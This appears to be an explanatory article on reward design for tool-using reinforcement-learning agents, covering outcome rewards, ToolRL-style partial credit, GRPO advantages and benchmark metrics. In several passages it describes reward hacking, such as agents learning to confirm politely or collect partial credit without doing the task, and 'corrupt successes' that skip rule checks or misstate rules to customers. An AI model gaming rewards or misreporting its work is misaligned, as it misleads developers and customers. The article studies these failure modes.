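# Decomposed rewards and metrics for tool-using reinforcement learning agents

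## How a tool-using agent is trained and scored

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to software that it can use to take actions, such as searching a database, running code or changing a flight booking. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest score is one number for whether the task succeeded. Developers can also compute component scores, which rate separate parts of the work, such as whether the agent picked the right tool, gave it the right date or followed the airline's rules. A decomposed reward is a training reward computed from several component scores.

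### Tool calls, runs and the environment

A tool call is an action in which the agent names a tool and supplies its arguments. An airline agent might call `update_booking` with a booking identifier, a flight number and a date. Software executes the call and returns an output, which the agent reads before it acts again. A run is one complete attempt at a task, including all its tool calls, tool outputs and messages. Many papers call a run a "trajectory" or "rollout".

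The tools act on an environment, whose state is whatever the tool calls can read or change. In *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used benchmark of customer-service tasks by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, the state is mainly a database. The airline part holds 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent reaches them through 13 tools, six of which can change the data. The agent also gets a document of rules. The tools enforce some of these, for example by rejecting a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply others itself. For example, baggage allowances vary with membership and cabin class, and the agent must work out how many bags the customer has to pay for. A second language model plays the customer, whose identity and wishes are also hidden parts of the state, as *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) notes in restating the set-up.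 Two runs of the same task can differ partly because the simulated customer, unlike the database tools, does not behave the same way every time.

The agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing actions. In a language model, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, including tool calls, given the run so far.

Researchers usually model the agent's interaction with its environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines it as follows. At step t the environment is in a state sₜ. The agent receives an observation oₜ, which shows only part of that state, such as one tool's output rather than the whole database. It takes an action aₜ, either a message or a tool call, and the environment moves to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The reward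 R(sₜ, aₜ) has one value when the task is complete, may have others for progress at individual steps, and is otherwise zero.

Some training schemes, such as the one described in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), use only the final reward of each run and no step rewards. If that final reward depends only on the final answer or the final state, it is an outcome reward. Yao and colleagues compute theirs by multiplying two checks, each worth 0 or 1: whether the final database is identical to the annotated target, and whether the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. The database check is there because an agent's closing message is weak evidence that the task was completed. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a booking agent ends by announcing a successful booking, but what counts is whether the reservation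 exists in the database. *When Interfaces Speak*, a ten-domain benchmark from October 2026, still builds its tasks around an exact match with a target database state.

### Rewards and metrics

The training algorithm uses rewards to update the model's weights, which changes the agent's policy. Metrics measure the agent without changing it, and people may use them to decide whether to release it.

The same formula can serve as a reward or a metric, because both assign a number to a finished run. Yao and colleagues call their number a reward although they train nothing with it, and its average over runs is the main metric of their benchmark. *Environments*, a page in the documentation for NVIDIA's NeMo Gym software, describes a verifier (the program that scores a run) whose scores are used as benchmark metrics in evaluation and as the reward in training. OpenAI's *Graders*, which the company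 is now phasing out, return a grade from 0 to 1 for either purpose. Demand seems to be greater for training than for benchmarking. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for a 2026 article on training environments in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. An employee of one supplier roughly guessed that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarking by ten or twenty to one.

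A mistake in the scoring formula has different consequences in a metric than in a reward. Suppose a scoring program gives full marks to any run that ends with a polite confirmation. If the program is used as a metric, it gives a fixed agent the wrong score, and someone who reads the runs can find the error. Training on the same score as a reward produces an agent that confirms politely and may do little else. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what its designers meant it to encourage. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment.

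Training and evaluation also call for tasks of different difficulty. For evaluation, Anthropic recommends keeping a set of tasks that the agent passes nearly every time, because a drop in the score shows that something has broken. A task that every run passes is useless for training because of how the training algorithm works.

In practice, people can also use metrics that describe an agent to change it. NVIDIA's page also lists rewriting prompts and tools in response to scores. This is slower than updating the weights, but a person rewriting a prompt can notice that a score has gone up for a bad reason, a check that a weight update lacks.

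### Five runs of one task

Take an airline agent whose task is to move a customer's booking to another flight if the fare allows it. In this instance the fare does allow it. The agent may make at most eight calls, and three are required:

- `get_booking(id)` returns the booking and its fare class
- `get_fare_rules(class)` returns what that class permits
- `update_booking(id, flight, date)` makes the change

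The software rejects an update to a booking that the agent has not looked up, but it does not require the agent to read the fare rules. Five runs of this task might go like this.

| Run | What the agent does | Calls | Reads the fare rules | Final state correct | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes the three required calls correctly | 3 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| B | Looks up the booking and updates it, with no fare check | 2 | No | Yes | 1 |
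| C | Repeats `get_booking` until the limit | 8 | No | No | 0 |
| D | Makes the three required calls, with a wrong date in the update | 3 | Yes | No | 0 |
| E | Tries the update first, with an identifier it has not looked up; after the rejection, makes the three calls correctly | 4 | Yes | Yes | 1 |

The success rate, the share of runs that meet the test of completion, is three in five, or 60%. More runs would make that figure more precise but no more informative about B or D. Other summaries of the same pass/fail results don't help much either. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that k runs of a task all succeed, to measure consistency. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. With three successes in five runs, pass^2 is 3/10, because three of the ten possible pairs of runs consist of two successes, and pass@2 is 9/10. The gap between 30% and 90%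 matters if the agent is to serve customers, but both figures would be the same if B had checked the fare.

Run B took a shortcut, a way of passing the test of success without doing the required work or following the required steps. The agent moved the booking without knowing whether the fare allowed it, and the fare happened to allow it. In one of τ-bench's own airline examples, the customer has a basic economy ticket, which the rules do not allow the agent to change, so B's two calls would have been a violation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run, since an agent could, for instance, process a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such results corrupt successes. Their term also covers an agent that makes the right change but tells the customer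 something false about the rules.

Run C contains a stall, which means the agent stops making progress before it reaches the goal, whether it keeps acting or gives up. Only the first of its eight lookups was useful. An agent that gave up after looking up the booking once would also have stalled, but with far fewer calls.

Run D is a partial failure, meaning a failed run in which some required parts were done correctly. It used the right three tools and got four of the five arguments right. Run C also fits this definition because its first call was correct, but it is mainly interesting for its stall. D came closer to succeeding than C but did more damage, because it put the customer on a flight on the wrong day, while C left the booking untouched. A component score for arguments doesn't capture that damage, since it measures only how close the calls were to being correct.

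In run E, which is none of these, the agent made an error, the software caught it, and the agent recovered with one extra call. It is not obvious whether a score should penalize the agent for this. An airline might not mind a rejected call that changes nothing, but it might object if the software had not rejected the call.

### One step of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses scores like these to update the agent. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training on mathematics problems, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the "workhorse" for improving reasoning with rewards that a program can verify. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, typically of comparable size, to predict the expected reward. GRPO does without this second model by sampling several runs of the same task and comparing each run's score with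 the group's average.

The advantage of a run is how much better it scored than that average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward of the run − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

For the five runs the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the mean is 0.6. Three runs lie 0.4 above the mean and two lie 0.6 below, so the standard deviation is √((3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 5) = √0.24, or about 0.49. Runs A, B and E each get an advantage of 0.4 / 0.49 = +0.82, and runs C and D each get −0.6 / 0.49 = −1.22. Dividing by five rather than four follows *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) and *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026), which also add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The update then makes the text of A, B and E more probable and the text of C and D less so. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain by moving a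 probability far from its old value.

An outcome reward gives the same advantage to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model wrote in a run. So the update discourages D's correct fare check as strongly as its wrong date. It reinforces B's omission as strongly as A's care, and E's rejected call as strongly as its three good ones. Tracing a result to the call that caused it is difficult, and Zhang and colleagues regard this as a central unsolved problem for long tasks.

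Sampling more runs partly fixes this problem. A helpful call will turn up more often in successful runs than in failed ones, so over many groups it will be rewarded more than it is penalized. But more runs won't teach the agent to check the fare if every training task involves a fare that allows the change, because skipping the check then never lowers the reward.

Group sizes vary. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question. Liu used eight runs per query for a financial adviser's assistant, after finding that four gave unstable advantages and sixteen added cost for little benefit. When all runs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) tries to fix by reusing earlier runs. A task with a pass rate of 100% therefore no longer works as a reward, though it can still serve as a metric. A pass rate of zero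 is just as useless for training, and several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 runs.

The formula also works with rewards other than 0 and 1, so a decomposed reward can be used directly. Under GRPO, the effect of partial credit depends on how the rest of the group did. Suppose the scoring program gave D 0.8 for getting four of its five arguments right and left the other rewards unchanged. The mean would rise to 0.76, D's advantage would be +0.10, and training would slightly reinforce the run that booked the wrong day. If C had also succeeded, the mean would be 0.96 and the same 0.8 would give D an advantage of −2.0. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which each reasoning step gets its own score, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and the steps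 after it.

### Four views of how far to score the process

Almost everyone agrees that a success rate alone is an incomplete measure of an agent's performance. Xu (2026), for example, recommends in *AI Agent Systems* that cost, delays and safety violations be reported alongside it. Researchers disagree about how to address the problem, especially in training.

One view is that developers should score only the outcome, because agents regularly find valid routes that a test's designers did not think of. Qian and colleagues instead add up scores for a tool call's tool name, argument names and argument values, and *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) adds scores for missing steps and wasted calls. Liu uses some parts as gates, which a run must pass to earn credit for the others, so good arguments earn nothing in a run that names a nonexistent tool. The remaining view is that developers can measure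 the process in as much detail as they like, as Cao and colleagues do, but should keep those measurements out of the reward.

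## The case for scoring only the outcome

The customer in the running example wants a seat on the new flight and does not care which tools the agent called or in what order. Developers who score only the outcome cite this as a reason. They also argue that many tasks can be completed in several valid ways, so checking the agent's steps will fail some good runs. Each added component also requires more scoring code, which may contain a mistake or give the agent something to exploit.

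Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, which describes a system for testing agents on business software, illustrates the problem with scoring the route an agent takes. An agent has to add a quiet-room request to a hotel booking. A test could require four calls in a fixed order: look up the booking, look up the customer, modify the booking, and update the support ticket. But an agent could complete the task and still fail this test if it read the ticket first, skipped the redundant customer lookup, or retried a lookup after a temporary fault. Run E, which read the fare rules and left the booking correct, would also fail a fixed-order test.

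Failed runs often show superficial signs of success. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the ThinkingBox paper, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 85% of them, the agent ended cleanly, with a message that marked the task as done. In 81% it had also made a call that changes data, and in 67% the last tool output contained no error either. These signs are crude, though, and a good component score might do much better. In 78% of the failed runs, the final database held a wrong value, the kind of error that a score for tool-call arguments could catch.

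### Comparing final states

The τ-bench test of the final database works only if each task has a single correct ending. Yao and colleagues annotate just the calls that change data, so the agent may look up anything. To make the ending unique, they write instructions for the simulated customer that settle every choice affecting the database. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. With vaguer instructions, the customer might choose differently each time, and an agent that followed the customer's choice would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running each retail task more than 40 times and inspecting those the agent rarely or never completed.

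ThinkingBox applies the same idea to 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. Every run starts in a fresh copy of the environment, so earlier runs cannot affect it. When the run ends, the scoring program runs checks that the agent cannot see and multiplies their results, each 0 or 1, so one failed check fails the run. For every task, it compares the whole final database with a target. A run therefore fails if the agent omits an update, creates a duplicate ticket or alters another customer's record. Some requirements leave no trace in the database, so for 30 tasks a language model, the LLM judge, also answers a yes-or-no question about the run. In the quiet-room task, the judge checks whether the agent told the customer that the room was subject to availability.

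Repeated runs get more information out of a pass/fail test. When Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks in a single run, but its chance of completing a task eight times out of eight was only about 25%. On ThinkingBox, with 20 runs per task, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same success rate (66.5% and 65.4%). But Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on 241 tasks and failed all 20 on 106, while GPT-5.4 passed all 20 on 128 and failed all 20 on 45. A business could probably plan around Claude Opus 5's results more easily, by sending the kinds of requests it consistently fails to a person.

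Published values of pass^k depend on the estimator. For a task with c successes in n runs, Yao and colleagues divide the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

This formula gave 3/10 for the five airline runs with k = 2. Li and colleagues use (c/n)^k, which gives (3/5)² = 0.36. They prefer it because the first formula gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. The choice matters most when k is large. With 20 runs and k = 20, a task with 19 successes scores 0 under the first formula and 0.95²⁰, about 0.36, under the second. That is why GPT-5.4's pass^20 is 25.25% in Microsoft's account and 30.62% in the paper.

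### Training on a single pass or fail

The best-known tool-calling result for a binary reward comes from Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), who used GRPO to train the Tool-N1 models in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*. A response earns 1 if it puts its reasoning and tool call inside the required tags and the call matches the annotated correct call in tool name and every argument. Otherwise it earns 0. On single-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls, this training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 76.95% to 84.82%. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 85.97% after training, and GPT-4o scored 83.97%.

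They also tried partial credit. Giving 0.2 for the right reasoning format, even when the call was wrong, lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 83.74%. Adding another 0.2 for the right tool name lowered it to 82.58%. They blame reward hacking, in which the model learns to collect the partial credit without making the right call, but accuracy figures alone can't confirm that, and the differences are only one or two points. Removing the format requirement from the binary reward lowered accuracy more, to 81.94%. That requirement concerns how the model works, so even the binary reward doesn't score only the outcome.

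Tool-N1's reward also scores one call at a time. In a multi-step task, the model receives the annotated earlier steps and must reproduce the next one, so a different but valid call earns 0. The result is therefore evidence against partial credit, but it provides little evidence about scoring only the final state.

Li and colleagues tested this more directly by training Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on 187 tasks outside the benchmark, with ThinkingBox's final verdict as the only reward. Its success rate on the benchmark rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, above GPT-6 Astra's 58.31%. So a final-state reward can teach an agent to do long tasks. All three of their training runs used this reward, so they don't show whether a decomposed reward would have done better.

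### Repairing the test

Run B is a problem for this view because it passes any comparison of final states without having read the fare rules. The usual reply is to fix the test rather than score the agent's steps. In the airline task, developers could include bookings whose fares forbid a change. The correct final state would then be an unchanged booking, and B's two calls would fail the test. If a quarter of the tasks were like this, an agent that never checked the fare would fail that quarter. The outcome reward would then favor checking, without requiring the agent to call `get_fare_rules`. An agent that found a valid way to learn the fare conditions from another tool would lose no reward.

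ThinkingBox does something similar with its starting records, which include earlier tickets, payments and approvals, so an agent that always opens a new ticket will often be wrong. A scoring program can also recompute a result instead of trusting the agent's figure. For a flight change, it could calculate the fee from the booking and the fare rules, then compare that with the amount charged.

This takes a lot of work, and a single test is less simple than it seems. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a corrected version of the airline benchmark, keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks. The excluded tasks had problems such as wrong passenger details in the answer key, ambiguous requests, or keys that required cancellations the airline's rules forbid, so that an agent had to break the rules to pass. Li and colleagues avoid some of these problems by leaving out tasks with more than one defensible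 ending. The argument from many valid routes therefore covers only tasks where those routes all lead to the same final state.

Hidden checks also can't detect anything the environment doesn't record, such as whether the agent asked the customer for confirmation. In 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks, the closing message has no effect on the score, so an agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly to the customer, and still pass.

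### Groups that teach nothing

The main objection to outcome rewards is that training wastes many GRPO groups, because a group teaches nothing when every run passes or every run fails. If each run succeeds independently with probability p and the group has G runs, all of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. As Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, sets out, the chance of a useless group is the sum:

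p^G + (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.05 and G = 8, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The table gives the share of useless groups for other values.

| Chance that a run succeeds | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

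The formula is symmetric, so a task that the agent completes 95% of the time wastes as many groups as one it completes 5% of the time.

Long tasks make the problem worse. An agent that must get ten calls right, with an independent 75% chance on each, succeeds in under 6% of runs. In about 63% of groups of eight runs, every run fails, and an outcome reward gives the agent nothing to learn from. Partial credit is attractive because failed runs would usually differ in how many calls they got right.

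The measured share of tasks that give no training signal is also high. Koyluoglu ran an untrained model eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics problems, and on 51.4% of them the runs all passed or all failed. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that up to 80% of tool-calling tasks gave no signal. On many of these, every run already earned the maximum reward. Partial credit doesn't help there, because a perfect run also gets full marks on every component.

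### Choosing better tasks

Defenders of outcome rewards respond by changing which tasks the agent trains on and how many runs each task gets. Li and colleagues estimated the untrained model's success rate on each candidate task and dropped tasks that looked too hard (below 8%) or too easy (90% or more). A filter applied only once becomes outdated because tasks get easier as the agent learns.

Dynamic sampling, introduced in *DAPO* (2025), filters during training instead. The trainer generates extra groups, discards those in which every run passed or every run failed, and continues until the batch is full. Li and colleagues also used it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that the discarded runs still use computation. At p = 0.05 and G = 8, about one group in three survives, so each useful group of eight takes about 24 runs. *DAPO* reports reaching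 the same performance faster with dynamic sampling, but Liu, Qian and colleagues observed that it significantly lengthened training. They instead skip any task on which every run succeeded in the previous one or two passes through the data. They also update the model on only the most contrasting runs in each group. Together, these changes made training 1.7 times as fast on single-turn tasks and 2.6 times as fast on multi-turn ones.

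Another option is to predict which tasks will produce mixed results before running them. Koyluoglu sorts tasks by how often the untrained model solves them, tracks which difficulty levels currently produce mixed results, and draws mostly from those levels. On mathematics, this raised the gain from training from 4.1 to 5.4 percentage points with no extra runs. *DAPO*'s method needed about twice as many runs to reach the same accuracy.

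All these methods favor tasks of middling difficulty, and an agent may never get to the hard ones. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this criticism of dynamic sampling and gives harder tasks more runs. That helps when success is rare, as the last column of the table shows, but not when p is zero.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model never succeeded, so it earned no reward. Two methods that score intermediate steps failed to help, as did one that encourages varied answers. When they mixed in an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes each, the model learned the hard task from the outcome reward alone.

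Their result is weaker evidence against component scores than it looks. The two step-scoring methods estimate whether a step makes eventual success more likely, so they usually provide no signal when no run succeeds. Comparison with a reference call can still credit a correct tool name in a failed run.

The choice of easy tasks also mattered. When the easier graphs had only two branches, the model often explored just two branches of the hard graphs before answering.

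Direct comparisons of binary rewards with partial credit disagree. *ToolSample* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with both and tested them on a wider range of BFCL tasks, including multi-turn ones. Models scored 53.91% with Tool-N1's binary reward and 56.96% with ToolRL's added-up scores, the reverse of the ranking in the Tool-N1 experiment. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that task selection may explain some of this variation. On API-Bank, another tool-calling benchmark, the binary reward reached 60.47% and the added-up reward 64.32% when the model trained on every task. When training concentrated on tasks near the model's current ability, along with some harder ones, the figures were 64.82% and 65.33%. Better task selection therefore removed most of the binary reward's disadvantage, even with groups of only four runs, where all four fail in 81% of groups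 on a task with a 5% success rate and leave the binary reward nothing to compare. The choice of reward still mattered, since a reward that used the tool name as a gate reached 72.19% with the same task selection.

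## The case for adding up scores for each part of a tool call

A binary reward gives a call with one wrong date the same 0 as a call to a tool that does not exist. Developers who add up component scores think this wastes information, especially when every run in a group fails. Tool calls suit component scoring because they have a fixed structure. A program can check the tool name, the argument names and each value separately, which is much harder with a line of mathematical reasoning.

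### Comparing a call with its reference

The best-known reward of this kind is ToolRL, by Qian and colleagues. It compares the agent's response with the reference calls, the annotated correct calls for that step. A response gets a format reward of 1 if it has the required sections in the right order, such as reasoning followed by a tool call, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward adds up three component scores:

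- for tool names, the number of names that appear in both the agent's calls and the reference calls, divided by the number that appear in either
- for argument names, the same ratio, calculated for each reference call and then summed
- for argument values, one point for each value that exactly equals the reference value

When a step needs several calls, the program pairs the agent's calls with the reference calls in whichever way gives the highest total, so their order does not matter. The highest possible total is

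maximum = 1 + number of reference calls + number of arguments in those calls

The correctness reward rescales the agent's total to a range from −3 to 3:

correctness = 6 × (total / maximum) − 3

With the format reward added, a response can earn anything from −3 to 4.

Run D's `update_booking` call had the right booking identifier and flight but the wrong date. The step has one reference call with three arguments, so the maximum score is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. D's call scores 1 for the tool name, 1 for the argument names and 2 for the values, which adds up to 4. Its correctness reward is 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 1.8, and the format reward of 1 brings the total reward to 2.8. A perfect call would get a total reward of 4. If the whole call had to match, D's call would get the minimum correctness reward of −3 and a total reward of −2.

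Suppose training samples four attempts at this update, all in the right format and all wrong:

| Attempt | Points out of 5 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 4 | 2.8 | +1.09 |
| No date | 3.67 | 2.4 | +0.65 |
| Wrong date and wrong flight | 3 | 1.6 | −0.22 |
| All three values wrong | 2 | 0.4 | −1.53 |

With all-or-nothing matching, all four attempts would get a reward of −2 and the agent would learn nothing from the group. ToolRL's reward moves the agent toward calls with fewer errors. It also makes the wrong-date call more likely, because it was the best of four flawed attempts. If the last two attempts had been perfect, the same call would have had an advantage of −0.70.

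The formula measures only how close a call is to the reference, which leads to some odd results. A call with no date earns less than one with the wrong date, even though the software would probably reject the call with no date, so the customer would lose nothing. Extra calls barely lower the score. An agent that makes the correct update twice in one response still earns 4, and one that adds a needless `get_booking` earns 3.4. A call to the wrong tool can also earn points for arguments that happen to match, which is the main complaint of researchers who prefer gates.

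### Does the partial credit help?

Qian and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples from three public datasets and found that more examples of the same kind made no noticeable difference. In some examples the right response is to answer without a tool. In others, the tools and arguments have random names, so the model has to rely on their descriptions. The researchers cut multi-step runs into single steps, put the earlier steps in the prompt, and sampled four responses to each prompt.

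On version 3 of BFCL, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 from 19.4% to 46.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 33.0% to 53.0% at 3 billion, and from 42.0% to 58.4% at 7 billion. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rose from 22.1% to 44.1%. Llama did just as well (44.2%) when trained to imitate correct responses to the same 4,000 examples, but the Qwen models scored about 6 to 22 points higher with the reward than with imitation.

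A high reward during training was not a reliable sign of a good agent. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model earned more reward when it learned by imitation before reinforcement learning, but it then scored 46% to 48% on BFCL, compared with 53.0% for the version that skipped imitation.

Partial credit may not be responsible for these gains, since a binary reward might have done as well. To test this, Qian and colleagues retrained three of the models with stricter versions of the reward. The mildest still gives credit for each correct value, but requires tool names and argument names to match the reference exactly. The next gives credit for a call's arguments only if all of them are right. The strictest gives credit only if everything matches. They also tried three changes to the balance between format and correctness, shown in the last three rows of the table.

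| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Names must match exactly | 40.7% | 52.1% | 39.8% |
| All of a call's arguments must match | 37.7% | 51.4% | 38.6% |
| Everything must match | 36.7% | 51.4% | 36.0% |
| Correctness from −1 to 1 | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
| Sudden shift from format to correctness | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
| Gradual shift from format to correctness | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |

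All-or-nothing matching lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by 9.5 points and Llama's by about 8, but the larger Qwen model's by only 1.6. The two most affected models were also the weakest before training. This fits the argument for partial credit, because a weak model more often gets every response in a group wrong. But with three models and one score for each setting, the evidence is only suggestive. The test did not include the 7-billion-parameter model, and at that size the Tool-N1 experiment found a small advantage for the binary reward.

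The losses also came from different kinds of tests. Llama's accuracy on BFCL's basic call tests fell from 74.4% to 52.0%. The small Qwen model's accuracy on those tests fell only from 78.0% to 76.4%, and much of its loss came from tests of whether it refrains from calling a tool when none fits.

More than half of the loss for both models came from the mildest change, requiring names to match exactly. That is surprising, because in a step with one reference call and one attempted call, the tool-name score is the same with or without this requirement. The change affects only the scores for argument names and for steps with several calls. Either those cases matter a great deal in training or some of the loss is due to chance.

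### Balancing format and correctness

The correctness reward's range of −3 to 3 looks arbitrary, and in many groups it has no effect. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which cancels the −3, and divides by the standard deviation. If all the responses in a group have the same format reward, the division also cancels the scale factor of 6. The range matters only when some responses in a group have the right format and others don't. Correctness can then vary by 6 points and format by 1, so correctness usually decides which response gets the highest total reward.

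When Qian and colleagues narrowed the range of the correctness reward to −1 to 1, all three models did worse. They then tried teaching format first. In one version, they kept the narrow range for the first 30 updates, roughly a quarter of the training, then abruptly restored the full range and halved the format reward. This version did even worse. A gradual shift worked better, raising scores by 2.8 points for Llama and 0.8 for the larger Qwen model, but lowering the smaller Qwen model's score by half a point. They conclude that changing the rewards helps when the change is smooth and hurts when it is abrupt.

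That may be right, but the mechanism is unclear. They chose 30 updates because models usually learn much of the format by then. After that, most groups should have uniform format rewards, so the balance should hardly matter. It is hard to see how it could lower the smallest model's score by almost 7 points, unless early training has a lasting effect or results vary a lot between training runs. They also tried a bonus for longer reasoning, which lowered accuracy for two of the three models.

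*Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also shifts weight gradually from format to correctness. Format is worth up to 3 points at the start of training and 2 at the end, while the maximum for correctness rises from 2 to 3. A response can earn up to one more point for reasoning of a suitable length, and the sum is divided by three. Half of the correctness score is for choosing the right tool, and the other half measures how much the words in each argument overlap with the reference. This scoring is even more generous than ToolRL's. If the scoring program splits dates at the hyphens, a date with the right year and month but the wrong day gets two-thirds of the credit for that argument.

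### From single steps to whole tasks

ToolRL's results are much weaker on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, in which the agent handles a series of requests. Three of the four trained models got under 5% of these tasks right, and the 7-billion-parameter model got 18.1%. The training method probably contributes to this. It scores one step at a time, and the prompt always contains the correct earlier steps, so the agent never practices recovering from its own mistakes. For example, an agent that tends to repeat `get_booking`, as in run C, would never have to choose its next step in training after a second or third useless lookup.

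Training on single steps can't be the whole explanation, and a better starting model seems to matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues also cut runs into single steps and used only 630 of them. Ordinary GRPO with their component reward still raised the multi-turn accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a newer model, from 28.75% to 42.75% on version 4 of BFCL.

Their main contribution is a way to include mistakes in training. When the agent makes a bad call, they add it and an error message to the prompt, then sample several new attempts. For most errors, a second language model writes the message, describing the problem without revealing the correct call. This raised multi-turn accuracy to 46.75%, mostly because the agent recovered from errors more often. The advantage remained when ordinary GRPO was given the same number of updates. The extra 4 points come from practicing recovery, so they don't show that the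 changing weights help.

Skills learned from reference calls can also carry over to tasks where only the answer counts. Qian and colleagues gave their models a web search tool and tested them on Bamboogle, whose questions require combining several facts. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 60.0% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 69.6% to 72.0% for the largest model. Imitating the 4,000 examples instead lowered the largest model's accuracy to 30.4%.

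### Scoring steps without a reference call

Reference calls take work to write, and they assume that each step has one right answer. In web research, for example, many different searches could be a sensible next step. Developers can instead use an LLM judge to score each step. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *StepTool*, give each tool call before the final answer this reward:

reward = α × call success + contribution

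Call success is 0 or 1, and α sets how much it counts. Simple rules first check the format of the call, and GPT-4 then reads the tool's output to see whether the call worked. This second check is useful because a tool may respond to an empty search with a request for an author's name instead of an error. Contribution is GPT-4's rating, from 0 to 5, of how much the call helped with the final answer. The reward for the last step depends on whether the agent solved the task.

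Yu and colleagues train with proximal policy optimization, which lets each step have its own advantage. A call's advantage depends on how its own reward and the discounted rewards of later steps compare with a second model's predictions. Run D's fare check could therefore have a higher advantage than the wrong update in the same run, whereas an outcome reward under GRPO penalizes both equally. In run C, the judge would presumably rate the first lookup as useful and the repeats as worthless, but each repeat would still earn the points for a successful call.

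On one set of tasks from ToolBench, a benchmark built on web services, this reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate to 61.1%. The same training method reached only 50.9% when it rewarded just the final answer, barely above the 50.6% from imitation. The advantage was smaller, 64.1% to 59.6%, when the agent could go back and explore alternatives. Setting the step rewards to zero while keeping the rest of the method also clearly lowered the success rate.

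GPT-4 graded both the training and test runs, so some of this gain may come from learning to produce results that GPT-4 grades highly. But the agent also called 87% of the tools that the benchmark lists as relevant, compared with 80% after training on the final answer alone, and that figure doesn't depend on GPT-4's grades. Choosing tools remained the hardest part. The share of errors in tool choice was 12.0% for a model that learned from its own successful runs and 7.9% for this agent, while wrong arguments were rare in both (1.6% and 1.0%).

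A judge without clear criteria can be inconsistent. *SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) points out that it may approve of a flawed step because the final answer was right, or mark down a sound approach because of a harmless error in a call. It could mark down Run E in the same way for its rejected update.

Jiang and Ferraro solve this by giving the judge a specific rubric for each part of the run. A language model splits earlier runs into subgoals, and a clustering program groups similar ones into about 500 skills for tool use, each with its own rubric. During training, a small model matches each subgoal to a skill, and GPT-5-mini scores it from 0 to 3. Under a mathematics rubric, for instance, an agent loses a point if it shows that a whole number is below 44.75 but doesn't conclude that the number is at most 44. Jiang and Ferraro also check the scores against results. If subgoals that scored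 2 led to success about as often as those that scored 3, the researchers raise the score of 2. The subgoal scores make up 30% of the reward and the final answer 70%.

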